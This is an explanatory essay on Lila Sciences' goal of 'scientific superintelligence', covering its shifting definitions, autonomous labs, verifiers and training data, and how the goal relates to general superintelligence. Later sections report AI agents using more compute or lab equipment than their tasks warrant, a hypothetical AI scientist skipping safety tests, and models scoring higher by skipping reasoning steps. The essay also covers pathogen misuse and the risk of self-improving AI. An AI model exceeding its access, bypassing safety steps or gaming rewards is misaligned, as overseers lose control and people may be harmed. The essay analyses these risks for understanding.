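# What Lila Sciences means by "scientific superintelligence"

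## What is Lila Sciences, and how does it define scientific superintelligence?

Lila Sciences is a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that develops AI models and connects them to robotic laboratories for research in biology, chemistry and materials science. Its stated mission is to build "scientific superintelligence". "Superintelligence" usually means AI that far outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Lila's phrase covers only science, and roughly means AI that carries out the scientific method better than people do. The company's statements differ on how much better, and at which parts of the method.

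Lila Sciences began inside Flagship Pioneering, a venture firm that starts biotechnology companies in its own laboratories, including Moderna, the best known. Both Flagship and Lila give 2023 as the founding year, though the work seems to have begun earlier. *Announcing Lila* (von Maltzahn, 2025), posted when the company came out of secrecy on 10 March 2025, describes about three years of building in Flagship's labs. Geoffrey von Maltzahn is Lila's co-founder and chief executive, and at the launch he was also a general partner at Flagship. Three of the colleagues he named in the post are important to the idea of scientific superintelligence. Andrew Beam is the chief technology officer and leads AI research. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, became chief scientist. Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist who had earlier led a team at OpenAI, heads work on "open-endedness", meaning search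 that keeps turning up new results without aiming at one fixed goal.

Lila launched with $200 million in seed money from Flagship and others. A second round of $350 million brought the total to $550 million, according to Lila Sciences' *Announcing Lila’s $350M Series A and Incredible Partners on Our Mission* (2025). The new backers included Nvidia's venture arm, and the round valued the company at more than $1.3 billion, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-AI lab Lila Sciences tops $1.3 billion valuation with new Nvidia backing* (2025). By June 2026 Lila was discussing a Series B round of about $2 billion, at a valuation of about $8.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Lila Sciences Said in Talks for Funds at $8.5 Billion Valuation* (2026). That round does not appear to have closed. On 2 December 2026 Faisal (2026), in *Amazon Bets Up to $100 Million on Lila Sciences'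 AI Labs*, relayed a Reuters report that Lila was still in talks to raise money at a much higher valuation.

### The scientific method as a cycle

All of Lila's definitions are based on the scientific method, which the company treats as a loop. In the launch post, von Maltzahn wrote that in science "we dream, model, hypothesize, experiment, interpret results, and repeat". In *Scaling Autonomous Science to Build Scientific Superintelligence*, Beam (2026) listed only hypothesis, experiment, observation, and revision.

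A chemist who wants a cheaper catalyst for making hydrogen from water might guess that a certain mixture of common metals will work nearly as well as platinum. She designs an experiment by choosing the proportions to try, the conditions, and a known catalyst to compare against. She then makes the samples and measures them. She has to interpret the measurements carefully, because a sample that looks good may simply have a rougher surface, or the instrument may have drifted. Then she revises her guess and repeats the process, perhaps dozens of times.

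The steps require different abilities. Making and measuring samples depends largely on throughput and precision, where machines have obvious advantages. Deciding whether a surprising measurement is a discovery or an experimental error takes judgement, as does choosing which hypothesis to spend the next month on. A system could easily be far better than people at one step and worse at another.

Von Maltzahn's list also starts earlier than Beam's, with "dream" and "model" before the hypothesis. Beam's starts with the hypothesis, so the decision to work on hydrogen catalysts rather than batteries or antibiotics is outside the loop. Any definition that refers to "every step" therefore requires more under von Maltzahn's list than under Beam's.

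### The statements in order of date

In the launch post of March 2025, von Maltzahn described the aim as systems that allow AI models to "conduct every step of the scientific method". This description leaves open how well the models perform each step, although he added that the platform had already beaten human benchmarks in several domains. In the accompanying press release, Lila Sciences' *The Future of Discovery*, he compared competitors with one another rather than with people, saying the leader in the pursuit would be the entity that runs the method "at the largest scale, speed and intelligence".

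The strictest version came soon afterwards, in *The scientific sprint*, an interview for IBM's online magazine Think. Von Maltzahn told Brodsky that Lila defines scientific superintelligence as the ability to conduct the scientific method "at a level beyond ...". This definition sets a human standard and applies it to each step separately. It is also the only one of these statements that opens with "We define", which is a reason to give it more weight than the others. But von Maltzahn was not consistent within the interview. He also predicted that science would go from being human-led to being "AI-assisted at every stage", which does not require AI to be better than the people it assists.

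Lila still used a human standard in October 2025, when it announced the close of its second funding round, but applied it to a narrower range of subjects. Von Maltzahn said the money would speed up, among other things, "superhuman scientific performance" in the most valuable areas of life science, chemistry and materials. In his January 2026 post, Beam set no threshold. He described reaching the goal by scaling up the scientific method through automated experiments, and wrote that Lila's infrastructure could serve nearly any field of science.

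Lila Sciences' *Scientific Superintelligence* (2026), a blog post from April, uses another wording, describing systems that perform the scientific method autonomously "at superhuman speed and scale". This keeps speed and scale from the previous year's press release but omits intelligence. The change may just be loose copywriting, but it alters what a system would have to do. A laboratory that runs a thousand experiments while a human group runs ten is superhuman in speed and scale even if all thousand are ordinary.

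The most recent definition appears in Lila Sciences' *What’s a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (September 2026), a profile of Stanley's group. The article defines scientific superintelligence as AI systems that "in many ways significantly exceed human intelligence across scientific domains" and that autonomously carry out the scientific method in AI Science Factories, the company's AI-run laboratories. The definition is background in a piece about something else, so it may not be a considered revision of the 2025 one, but it is still the company's own published definition.

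### "Every step" and "in many ways"

The 2025 interview definition requires a system to exceed the human standard at every step of the scientific method, so falling short at one step disqualifies it, however large its lead elsewhere. The September 2026 wording requires a large lead in "many" ways, but it gives no number and does not require the ways to be steps of the method. Reading speed, memory and breadth of knowledge could all count, and on a generous reading, ordinary software already exceeds people in many ways.

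The 2026 definition is also stricter than the 2025 one in three ways. It requires a *significant* lead over people rather than any lead, requires that lead across scientific domains where the 2025 version doesn't mention breadth, and adds a condition about autonomy. A system that is slightly better than people at every step of catalyst research, but can't do biology and needs technicians to mix its samples under its direction, would arguably meet the 2025 definition. It would fail the 2026 one on all three counts. Because each definition can include systems that the other excludes, whether a system counts as a scientific superintelligence can depend on which wording is used.

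The statements do not consistently distinguish autonomy from capability. A system is autonomous if it completes the cycle without human intervention, and capable if it completes the cycle well. A robotic laboratory could run unaided for a year and produce mediocre science, while a model might reason better than any living chemist and still need a person to handle the equipment. The launch post is about autonomy, the IBM interview about capability, and the September 2026 article about both. Evidence for one is therefore not evidence for the other, and showing that the laboratories run by themselves would only partly justify the name "scientific superintelligence".

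### A goal and a product

In most of these statements, scientific superintelligence is a future goal that Lila "aims" at or is "building". But since its launch, the company has also used the phrase for something that already exists. The launch post opens by introducing "the world's first scientific superintelligence platform", and a few lines later von Maltzahn describes scientific superintelligence as the mission that the new capital will fund. The first phrase could mean "a platform for reaching scientific superintelligence". Flagship, however, writes on its page that "we are introducing scientific superintelligence", which is harder to read that way.

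In September 2026, Lila Sciences used the term both ways on its homepage. It wrote that it "is building Scientific Superintelligence" and, further down, told customers in the present tense that "Scientific Superintelligence™ is in service of your programs". The company also said there, again in the present tense, that its "operating system for science" executes the entire scientific method autonomously, without comparing the system to people.

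Lila said in October 2025 that it was admitting the first commercial customers to its platform. The investment research firm Sacra describes two offerings in *Lila Sciences*. With Catalyst, a customer's scientists use Lila's model and laboratory capacity for their own programmes, and with Creation, Lila runs a whole search and delivers the resulting molecules or materials. Newsroom America's *Amazon Launches Discovery Labs With $100 Million Push to Find New Materials* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 Amazon committed up to $100 million to a programme that uses Lila's AI and laboratories. Selling the platform does not show that it meets any of the definitions above, because customers have good reasons to buy a fast automated laboratory that falls well short of them.

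The ™ sign makes the phrase more like a product name. Beam used it in January 2026, writing of "Lila's mission of Scientific Superintelligence™", and it also appears on the homepage, though not at every mention. In the United States, a company may put ™ beside a phrase without filing anything, while ® requires a registration. Lila is therefore claiming the phrase as a brand, but we can't tell from the sign whether it has applied to register it. It is awkward to use the same phrase as a brand and a technical term. A trademark identifies whose product something is, whatever the product's abilities, whereas people can test a system against a technical term with a threshold and find that the system falls short.

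### Better than whom?

Lila doesn't say in any of these statements whether "human intelligence" means that of one scientist, a team, or a whole field. One scientist can attend to a few experiments at a time and knows a narrow literature well. A good team combines specialists who catch each other's errors. A field consists of thousands of people working in parallel for decades, many of them on ideas their colleagues consider hopeless, some of which turn out to be right. A robotic laboratory could surpass one scientist at running experiments almost as soon as it starts operating. Surpassing a whole field at generating hypotheses would mean finding promising ideas that nobody in the field had thought of.

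Von Maltzahn's remarks imply two different human standards. When he told Brodsky that Lila's laboratories could run thousands of experiments at once "instead of testing one hypothesis at a time", the implied comparison was with a single scientist or a small laboratory, since no field works on one hypothesis at a time. In the same interview he predicted that practically all of science would "change hands" within ten years, which would take systems able to stand in for whole fields. Lila's April 2026 blog post likens the present to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, but this does not clarify the standard either. Science lacks the champion, agreed rules and final score that chess has, so someone would have to choose the human standard before anyone could say that a system had beaten it.

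The statements also leave unclear whether the standard is a typical scientist or the best one, and whether that scientist may use AI tools. If the scientist can use the same models, the standard rises as the models improve.

### One system under two definitions

Suppose a system designs, runs and analyses experiments in biology, chemistry and materials science without help, and does this far better than any human team. But it chooses its own research questions about as well as a competent scientist would.

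This system fails the 2025 definition because it only matches one competent scientist at choosing questions. The definition is vague about whether the human standard is a scientist, a team or a field, but the system doesn't surpass any of them. It could avoid failing only if the cycle starts at the hypothesis, as Beam has it, and choosing a question isn't one of the steps. There is a good case that the same system meets the September 2026 definition. It significantly exceeds people in several respects, does so across domains, and executes the method on its own. It also chooses its own questions, though not especially well, and "many ways" doesn't require it to choose them well. Still, it isn't certain that the system passes, because nobody has said how many ways are enough.

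People disagree about how much the weak step matters. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued in a post that Brodsky quotes that breakthroughs come from challenging what everyone believes, as Copernicus did, and that AI will give us "a country of yes-men on servers". If Wolf is right, the system in the example lacks the most important part of science, and calling it "superintelligence" overstates what it can do. Payel Das, a researcher at IBM, told Brodsky that human experts define the problems and AI agents then learn, reason and suggest solutions. On Das's view, the system would be enormously useful as it is, whatever it was called.

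Lila's account of its work in September 2026 is closer to Das's picture than to the 2025 definition. Lila Sciences writes that people will still need to set priorities and allocate resources. David D'Ambrosio, a scientist in Stanley's group, adds that the cycle will need people for "sanity-checking" and for their own creative input, and his colleague Thomas Sheppard thinks that transformative creativity probably requires another breakthrough. Human control of priorities is compatible with the stricter 2025 definition, since people might keep that control because they pay for the research and live with the results, however good the machine's judgement is. The need for sanity checks is harder to reconcile with a system that exceeds human intelligence at every step. In the Amazon programme, too, the customer supplies the problems, which are cooling for data centres, lower-carbon fuels, packaging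 coatings and flaws in quantum computers. Lila's AI then proposes the next experiment, and its robots run it.

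## Why does Lila think AI must run its own experiments?

Lila's case for building laboratories starts from a shortage of training data. Developers trained large language models on text people had put on the internet, and Beam wrote in January 2026 that this supply is finite and largely used up. He wants a replacement that doesn't run out, and he proposes experiments because each one can produce a fact that nobody has written down.

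A shortage of text wouldn't by itself make robots necessary, because developers can also get training data through reinforcement learning. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a verifier scores each attempt, and training makes the choices behind the high scores more likely. This has worked well in mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a set of software tests can score an answer quickly and with little compute. Most of science has no such checker. For example, whether a new alloy resists corrosion depends on facts that may not be recorded anywhere. For some tasks, Beam said in NEJM AI Grand Rounds' *Can AI Accelerate Science?* (2025), a podcast interview, "nature has to be the verifier".

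Beam also doubts that a model can get the facts by reading papers. In the same interview he called the scientific literature "a record of a debate under varying incentive structures", in which authors publish the most flattering version of their findings and rivals publish rebuttals. A model that has read both sides can list the hypotheses that fit the published data, but choosing between them takes either strong assumptions or an experiment. In Tech Brew's *Lila Sciences aims to build AI that thinks outside the box*, he said a model that had read everything could offer interesting hypotheses, "most of which are going to be false".

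Beam's earlier research at Harvard is a useful test of this argument, though he didn't present it as one. A 2003 trial had found that a hormone drug called 17-OHPC prevented premature births in women at risk. Beam and his colleagues used insurance records to imitate a trial and found essentially no benefit. A second randomised trial was also negative, and the US regulator withdrew the drug, citing the insurance study among its evidence. The second trial resolved the disagreement, as Beam's argument would lead us to expect. But it contradicted the first trial, so a single experiment can settle less than the argument allows. Careful analysis of existing records also gave the same answer as the second trial, so existing data can sometimes settle more.

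Where an accurate simulator exists, it can verify results much more cheaply than a laboratory. Rafa Gómez-Bombarelli, Lila's chief scientific officer for physical sciences, built his academic career on simulating molecules. In a July 2026 interview on the podcast Latent Space, transcribed as StationLM's *The Lab of the Future Should Feel Like a Data Center* (2026), he said that simulations of materials are still not predictive enough and that models trained on them inherit their errors. He suggested that with better simulations, Lila might not have needed an automated materials laboratory. The need for physical experiments therefore varies by field and could shrink as simulations improve.

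### One pass through an AI Science Factory

Lila builds its model on an existing open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), often Nvidia's Nemotron. Beam estimates that Nvidia trained Nemotron on about 30 trillion tokens. Internet text is therefore still the foundation, and Lila adds to it.

Suppose the task is to find a porous material that absorbs carbon dioxide. The model reasons in writing about which materials might work and uses software tools such as simulators as it does so. Laboratory instruments are also tools, so the model requests a synthesis or a measurement much as it requests a calculation. The samples often sit in a plastic plate with 96 small wells. A magnetic track levitates the plate and carries it between instruments, where a robot arm lifts it in and out. Staff still do some of the handling. The instruments measure the samples, and the system also records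 conditions such as humidity, which may explain an odd result.

Lila then uses the result in two ways. The model reads it and plans the next experiment. The training system also treats it as a reward and adjusts the model's parameters so that future attempts resemble the successful ones. This training is harder to schedule because some experiments take minutes and others take weeks. One solution Beam described is to train several expert models in parallel, then transfer what they have learned to a central model.

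Lila Sciences' *A New Kind of Scientific Reasoning Model* calls the factories "the world's largest verifier for science". But someone still has to interpret the instruments' readings. The podcast's hosts brought up a controversy over an automated laboratory in Berkeley, where researchers had allegedly misread their measurements. Gómez-Bombarelli agreed that AI-led work must meet the same standard as any other. A material can also pass every laboratory test and still be useless. Amazon gave this as a reason for its programme with Lila, according to Newsroom America, saying that materials that do well in the lab often cost too much, wear out quickly or prove impossible to make in quantity. Reinforcement learning improves whatever the verifier measures, so rewarding a model only for laboratory readings does not train it to avoid these problems. Gómez-Bombarelli said that Lila is trying to make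 its verifiers account for them.

A high reward also doesn't prove that the model reasoned well. Beam said that during training some models skipped the intermediate steps, or repeated the final answer over and over, and sometimes scored higher for it, though Lila isn't sure why.

*The Little Scientist* (2026) suggests that the verifier may account for most of the success of such loops. Its researchers had a language model form, test and revise hypotheses to design an algorithm that finds recurring patterns in DNA. About 17 of 64 attempts brought an improvement, and the final algorithm scored 0.842 on one benchmark, against 0.803 for an established program. The researchers then removed the hypotheses and the memory of earlier attempts, drawing separate designs from the same model and selecting among them by score. This worked just as well and reached the same ceiling. The result comes from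 a single task carried out entirely in software, but it supports Lila's emphasis on verifiers. It also means that a loop can succeed without the model using the scientific method in any meaningful sense.

### The bitter lesson and the bet on breadth

Lila builds one general platform rather than a separate tool for each field. Lila Sciences' *Our Mission* attributes this choice to "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton. Sutton looked back over decades of work on problems such as chess, Go and speech recognition, and observed that general methods that exploited growing computing power had repeatedly overtaken programs with researchers' own expertise built in.

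As a young researcher, Beam trained small models on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, and they got about 40% right. GPT-3 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained to predict text in general, later handled the exam more or less as a by-product. He concluded that one should always work on the most general form of a problem.

Lila applies the lesson from computing to experiments. In pharmaphorum's *Scientific 'superintelligence' firm Lila launches with $200m*, Noubar Afeyan, Flagship's chief executive and Lila's chairman, hypothesised that scaling up experimentation will "unlock emergent abilities". The company told Reuters (2025) that leadership in AI for science will depend on having the largest automated laboratory, not just the biggest data centre. The weak point is that Sutton's argument relies on computation becoming exponentially cheaper, and there is no comparable trend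 for chemicals or for the time cells take to grow. Beam, who in January described the extension to science as a bet, concedes that "you can't make the ribosome go faster", referring to the part of a cell that makes proteins.

Lila is also betting that training across many fields helps in each of them. One of the podcast's hosts asked Beam why a drug company would still need a model once it had the data to train one. Beam accepted the objection for a single narrow field, but argued that a model trained on many fields needs less data in the next one, just as coding models benefited from training on poetry and recipes. He said Lila's general model often beats specialised models given the same number of samples. Gómez-Bombarelli added that chemistry learned from drug molecules had helped the model reason about metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous crystals.

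This is plausible, but neither of them gave scores. Beam said the team hadn't examined the model's internals to see whether, for example, work on catalysts informs work on proteins. The host had mostly seen little transfer of this kind. A convincing test would compare a broadly trained model with a specialist of the same size on new experiments and let outsiders see the results.

### What the token counts measure

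In January 2026, Beam wrote that Lila had produced "trillions" of scientific tokens, and he put the internet at about 15 trillion. In a July interview, he gave Lila's total as 10 trillion. Latent Space's page for the interview lists over 10 trillion, "all experimentally validated". Taken at face value, these figures mean Lila had generated about two-thirds as much material as the internet holds.

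However, Beam explained that the tokens come from reasoning traces, which the model writes itself and which mix English, requests to tools and feedback from experiments, so most of this material isn't measurements. The comparison with the internet is only one of length, and Lila's model can write as much as the company's computers allow, whereas people wrote most of the text on the internet.

The token count is also a poor guide to the number of experiments. Suppose, for illustration, that the average trace is 10,000 tokens long. Ten trillion tokens would then make a billion traces. If each needed its own experiment, Lila would have had to run about 900,000 a day for three years. It is hard to see how a company with dozens to hundreds of instruments could do that, unless many results came from pooled tests, in which one container holds a huge number of variants. Lila could also check many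 traces against a single stored result. Beam mentioned judging answers by experiments the company had already done, and said it also uses public data sets and simulators. So "experimentally verified" probably doesn't mean one new experiment per trace.

Beam agrees that tokens differ in value. He said his own genome would add only a couple of kilobytes to what a reference genome already contains. The number of independent experiments, their error rates, and how much each additional batch improves the model's predictions would be more informative than the number of tokens. Lila has about a thousand scientific test environments for its models and says it will almost certainly release some of them, which would let outsiders check part of this.

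### How many rounds fit in a year

Lila says it values fast rounds of experiments over large but noisy batches. When a model learns from each result before planning the next experiment, the rounds have to run one after another. If making a sample takes *m* days and measuring it takes *t* days, a year allows 365 / (*m* + *t*) rounds.

Suppose making a sample takes 2 days and measuring it takes 10, so a year allows about 30 rounds. Lila reports that it made one test, of how much gas a porous material absorbs, roughly 2,500 times faster. With the same speedup, the 10-day measurement would take about six minutes, and a year would allow about 182 rounds. The gain is only sixfold because making the sample now takes almost all the time, and even an instant measurement would add less than one more round.

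The real gain would be smaller still, because Lila's figure refers to throughput. Gómez-Bombarelli said that the standard test takes about a day per sample and the new one handles 96 samples in about an hour. That is roughly 2,300 times (24 × 96) as many samples per day, but the wait for a result is only 24 times shorter. In the example, the 10-day wait would fall to 10 hours, allowing about 151 rounds a year. Each round could cover 96 materials instead of one if the laboratory can also make 96 in two days. The total would then rise from about 30 materials a year to about 14,500, but the number of rounds, and so of chances to learn from a mistake, would rise only fivefold.

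The fast test is also less accurate, because it measures a different property as a proxy for gas absorption. Its accuracy depends on how closely the two match.

### Wolf's objection and the open-endedness team

Faster rounds help a model answer a question that someone has already chosen. Thomas Wolf, the Hugging Face co-founder, thinks the choice of question matters most. He recalls in *The Einstein AI model* that he was an excellent student and then a mediocre researcher, because he could answer any exam question but struggled to doubt what he had learned. He argues that developers are producing the same kind of student by training and testing models on questions with known answers. A scientific revolution, he says, starts when someone asks, "What if everyone is wrong about this?"

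AI's successes in mathematics don't refute Wolf's argument. When he made it in March 2025, he already expected AI to produce at least one proof more elegant than the best mathematicians' work, and said it wouldn't count as a change of paradigm. Fortune (2025) reports that he drew a comparison with Go, saying that mastering the game is impressive but inventing it would be a greater feat. In his comparison, the scientific equivalent of inventing Go is asking a truly original question.

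Running experiments addresses part of this objection. A model trained only on textbooks gets little evidence of their errors, and experiments can supply it. But somebody first has to think the experiment is worth running. Beam accepts this point. He said on the podcast that a system can't be a scientific superintelligence if it is "just a good test taker", and that reinforcement learning tends to produce good test takers. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (White and Jauhar, 2026) describes a similar conflict between training on checkable tasks and the novelty and serendipity of creative research. The system in the paper still uses reinforcement learning, but it rewards ideas for being novel as well as relevant and useful.

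Lila is addressing Wolf's point with Kenneth Stanley's open-endedness team, which had nine members in September 2026. Stanley told Tech Brew that solving a given problem is "somewhat orthogonal" to having an interesting idea when nobody has set a problem. He came to this view through Picbreeder, a website he and his students built in 2007. Users clicked on a picture they liked, and the software produced mutated descendants of it. Stanley once picked a picture that looked something like an alien face, and several generations later it had become a racing car. Someone trying to breed a car by keeping only the most car-like picture each time would probably have thrown the face away.

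Quality-diversity search turns this observation into a procedure. In a common version, the researcher chooses features on which solutions can differ and uses them to divide the possibilities into boxes. For catalysts, the features might be the main metal and the acidity in which the catalyst works. The algorithm takes a solution from one box, alters it, tests the new version and finds the box where it belongs. It keeps the new version if that box is empty or holds a worse solution. The search returns the best catalyst it found for each combination of metal and acidity, whereas an ordinary optimiser would return only the best one overall. Keeping the weaker catalysts is useful because a mediocre nickel catalyst may be two alterations away from an excellent one.

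The method has limits that matter for Wolf's objection. In this version a person chooses the features, so the algorithm has no box for a discovery that is new in some other way. It also needs a great many tests, which cost much more in a laboratory than in software. Stanley's group is trying to go beyond this method. According to Lila Sciences, one member of the group is designing software that tracks a language model's earlier ideas and asks for different ones, and the group is also studying how to judge whether an idea is interesting.

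The team doesn't think it has solved the problem. Thomas Sheppard sees some "incremental or derivative creativity" in current systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, but expects that transformative creativity will need another breakthrough. Joel Lehman, Stanley's long-time collaborator, is more hopeful because evolution, a simple process, produced us. The team planned to release a set of papers and a white paper in autumn 2026. They don't appear to be out as of early December, though a paper by individual members could easily go unnoticed.

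Wolf also suggested testing for this ability by seeing how a model approaches a recent discovery that isn't in its training data. Du and Chung (2026) ran a similar test in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* They took three papers from a leading machine learning conference, gave a group of AI agents the main question of each, withheld the results and cut off web access. Then they counted how many of the findings the agents rediscovered. On two further tasks without a reference paper, some of the agents' discoveries closely matched ones that researchers reported after the models' knowledge cutoff. This is real progress on loosely defined problems, and it took no physical laboratory. But for the three papers, people supplied the questions, and Wolf cares most about the ability to come up with the question.

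### Can a general model do without the laboratory?

In July 2025 Beam predicted that GPT-6 would not be an "oracle that can just reason from first principles" using what science already knows. AI has already produced new results without a laboratory when a computer can check the answers. Lila Sciences acknowledges that AlphaEvolve discovered more efficient ways to do certain calculations, and the language model in *The Little Scientist* designed its DNA algorithm entirely in software.

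These cases don't contradict Beam's prediction. In both, a program acted as a verifier by scoring each attempt, so the systems weren't reasoning from first principles alone. Beam had also already described mathematics and coding as easy to verify. It is harder to verify whether a new molecule damages the liver. Even so, his exam story suggests a risk for Lila. OpenAI and its rivals work on a more general problem, and their models may come to need fewer experiments than Lila expects.

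The evidence from biology is more mixed. Researchers have searched DNA databases with computers and found new systems related to CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. These discoveries count against the idea that AI has little left to learn from existing data. But a DNA sequence gives only clues to what an enzyme does, so biologists still need experiments to confirm it.

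## How does scientific superintelligence differ from general superintelligence?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition of general superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He described it as an intellect that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, used similar wording in its *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025, which describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The statement now has more than 71,000 signatures.

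Lila's term covers a smaller range of tasks than general superintelligence. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher who signed the statement, explained its definition of superintelligence by listing "persuasion, hacking, R&D, politics", as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Of these, only research and development clearly belongs to Lila's goal. But a system that surpassed people at all of science would have to be extremely good at reading, planning, programming and mathematics, and most of those abilities are useful outside science too.

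The human standard also differs. The statement's standard is "all humans", so the AI has to beat the best person in the world at each task by a significant margin. Lila refers to "human intelligence" without saying whose, and only its 2026 definition requires a significant lead. A system slightly better than a typical chemist might meet Lila's 2025 standard in chemistry and still fall far short of the statement's.

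Both general definitions concern thinking, so a program that only answers typed questions could qualify. Lila's term is more demanding because the system also has to carry out experiments. Scientific superintelligence is therefore not simply a part of general superintelligence. A general superintelligence might design better experiments than any scientist, but it couldn't execute the scientific method without access to laboratory instruments.

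Finally, the general definitions don't mention a purpose, while Lila Sciences wants to speed up discovery in medicine, materials, energy and defence. But that purpose is the company's, and the same system would have the same abilities if its owner had other plans.

### Would the statement's prohibition cover Lila's goal?

The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it "will be done safely and controllably". Read literally, the prohibition wouldn't cover Lila's goal, because science involves far fewer than "essentially all cognitive tasks".

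The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), describes superintelligence more loosely, as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. Whether Lila's goal meets this definition depends on how we count tasks. If we count the kinds of work people do for a living, it might not, because most of that work isn't science. But if we count basic tasks such as remembering, calculating and planning, a system that surpassed everyone at science would probably surpass them at most of these too.

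The campaigners' reasons partly support Lila's work and partly count against it. According to Hardin, leading figures want controllable AI tools that solve specific problems in areas such as health and energy, which sounds like what Lila does. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who signed the statement, wants tools that help cure diseases but "not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Lila hopes to cure diseases using an autonomous system that exceeds human intelligence in many ways. Someone who shares Moore's view could reasonably oppose that goal, even though the statement's text does not cover it.

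Mowshowitz, who also signed the statement, thinks it should rule out any action that has a substantial chance of directly causing superintelligence. A system better than people at every science would also be better at AI research, and might be able to build a general superintelligence. On his reading, the prohibition could therefore apply to the last stages of Lila's project, though hardly to its present work on catalysts.

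Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposes the statement, says he can't see how existing research could continue in practice under an "until proven safe" rule. Lila illustrates the difficulty, because a regulator would have to decide when a model trained on one science after another had become too general. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances in capability while preserving access to current, safe applications. Under terms like these, Lila could probably keep using today's models, but whether it could train stronger ones would depend on what those models could do.

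### George Church's case for a narrow focus

George Church, Lila's chief scientist, thinks restricting superintelligence to science makes it safer. When the interviewer in Lifespan Research Institute's *George Church on Building “Scientific Superintelligence”* remarked that the company was talking about superintelligence, Church replied, "Scientific, not general superintelligence." He said he was not a doomsayer, but that artificial general intelligence had an unappealing ratio of benefit to risk. He thought AI applied to science was more likely to benefit society.

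Church asked the interviewer to imagine a group of people with total power, infinite resources and no guidance. They might "go rogue", and he thinks an intelligence completely alien to us would be more likely to. He therefore called keeping the focus narrow "the first step" towards responsibility. He said Lila isn't empowering an AI to consider whether humans are "the best thing or not", a question he called dangerous "at least for starters", until the new intelligence has had time to adjust to the real world. He is arguing for doing science first, without ruling out general systems later.

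Church also wants software that can explain why it does things. Asked whether he would prefer a weaker model that people can understand or a stronger one that they can't, he said he leaned "pretty heavily" towards interpretability. He argued that scientists and drug regulators want to know the mechanism behind a result, and that black boxes tend to hide artefacts and dead ends. He also thinks interpretable models are safer. The interviewer doubted that companies racing each other would take the time. Church called this fair, but suggested that people who study mechanisms may reach the goal faster.

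Lila's training results partly support the interviewer's view, since models that skipped their intermediate steps sometimes scored higher. If that pattern continues, the company will have to give up some performance to get the interpretability Church wants.

### Narrow purpose, broad ability

Church's argument works best if a focus on science produces a narrow system, but Lila is trying to build a system with broad abilities for that purpose. Following the bitter lesson, it is building "a single, general platform" in place of many specialised tools. Church, however, spoke of "models, plural", with a language model as the interface and a specific model for each scientific enterprise. Such models might be easier to confine. But he added that Lila is getting better at learning from each specific model how to make the next, and Beam has described a general model that often beats specialised ones.

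Science also includes research on AI. A researcher tests a hypothesis about a new training method by training a model and measuring the result, much as a chemist tests a catalyst. Jeff Clune, a longtime collaborator of Kenneth Stanley, co-founded Recursive Superintelligence to pursue this kind of research. He told Lila Sciences that the company was the closest analogue he knew to Stanley's team at Lila, except that it applies open-ended search to self-improving AI rather than the physical sciences.

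The risk depends heavily on what the AI researches. When Recursive Superintelligence finds a better way to build AI, the improved AI can carry out the next search, so gains may compound, whereas a better catalyst gives Lila's AI one more result to learn from. Experiments on AI also run on computers, without waiting for cells to grow. Lila's listed subjects, from DNA to coatings, keep it out of this self-improvement loop for now. But Beam has written that Lila's infrastructure could serve nearly any field of science, and the word "scientific" doesn't exclude AI research. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, warns that using agentic systems (AI that pursues goals by taking actions) to build smarter AI is "particularly dangerous".

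Biology and chemistry carry a more immediate risk. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that the knowledge behind gene therapy can also help someone engineer a pathogen. Until now, anyone who wanted to misuse that knowledge also needed years of training, controlled materials and the practical skill to fix failed experiments. AI scientists connected to automated laboratories might let untrusted people get around these obstacles. The paper therefore distinguishes the danger of spreading information from the danger of giving someone new capabilities. An ordinary chatbot mostly poses the first danger, while a system that can also run experiments poses both.

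AI can cause harm even when nobody intends it. The same paper gives the example of an AI scientist that, for efficiency, skips safety tests on cells and goes straight to animals. Payel Das, the IBM researcher, told Brodsky that AI models on their own might come up with unsafe solutions such as toxic materials.

Limiting a superintelligence to science removes some risks but not others. It may rule out a system that manipulates elections, but it doesn't make its work in biology any safer.

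### Restricting what the system may do

Church could answer that an AI can have broad knowledge without having broad power. A chemistry professor knows how to make many poisons, but her university still controls what she can order and who can enter the laboratory. Lila can likewise choose its system's goals, the instruments the system can use and the customers who receive the results. Church's own example supports this answer, because the imagined group was dangerous due to its total power, infinite resources and lack of guidance. A company can withhold power and resources from an AI however much the AI knows.

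*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, warns about agents that can use more computing power, data or laboratory equipment than their task warrants. Written instructions to the model only partly contain this risk. It would be safer to match each agent's access to its task and enforce the limit outside the model, so that an agent studying coatings could not order a biology experiment. Das recommends similar measures for people, including checks on users' intentions and limits on access to AI-generated discoveries.

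Lila is well placed to do this because it runs the laboratories. A developer that releases a model for download loses control over what users connect it to, whereas requests to Lila's robots have to pass through Lila's equipment. Lila has less control over information, because once it has given a customer a design or a set of instructions, another laboratory could use them.

This is a good defence of Lila's approach, but it weakens Church's contrast. If restrictions on access make a broad scientific system safe, similar restrictions should also make a general system safer, and limiting the system to science matters less. The limit still has some value, because restrictions are easier to write for a system with fewer legitimate uses. Lila can refuse every request unrelated to an approved research programme, while the developer of a general assistant has to judge almost anything a user might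 ask.

### What Lila says it is doing about safety

Von Maltzahn told Brodsky that AI-generated discoveries "go through rigorous validation before they're applied in real-world settings". This is more reassuring about ineffective drugs than about misuse, because validation normally checks whether a discovery does what its makers intended, and a dangerous substance could pass.

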